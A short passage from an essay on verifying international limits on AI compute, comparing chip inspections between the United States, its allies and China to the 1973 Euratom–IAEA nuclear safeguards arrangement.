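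The 1973 settlement offers a more promising model. An allied inspectorate could keep the accounts and do most of the counting, as Euratom does, while an international body drew its own samples and ran its own location servers. China would probably want its nationals on that body's staff, as Soviet nationals were at the IAEA. The allies could ask for the right to reject individual inspectors. They could also ask that the body report its conclusions without handing over its data, because anyone who obtained a full list of where the best accelerators are could use it to pick targets.

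China would still need to check what the chips were doing and whether any were missing from the list, and both would require much more access than counting chips. If the United States offered a few selected data centres for inspection, as it did with the Yankee power station, the offer would be worth little to China, because a forbidden training run could take place in any of the others.
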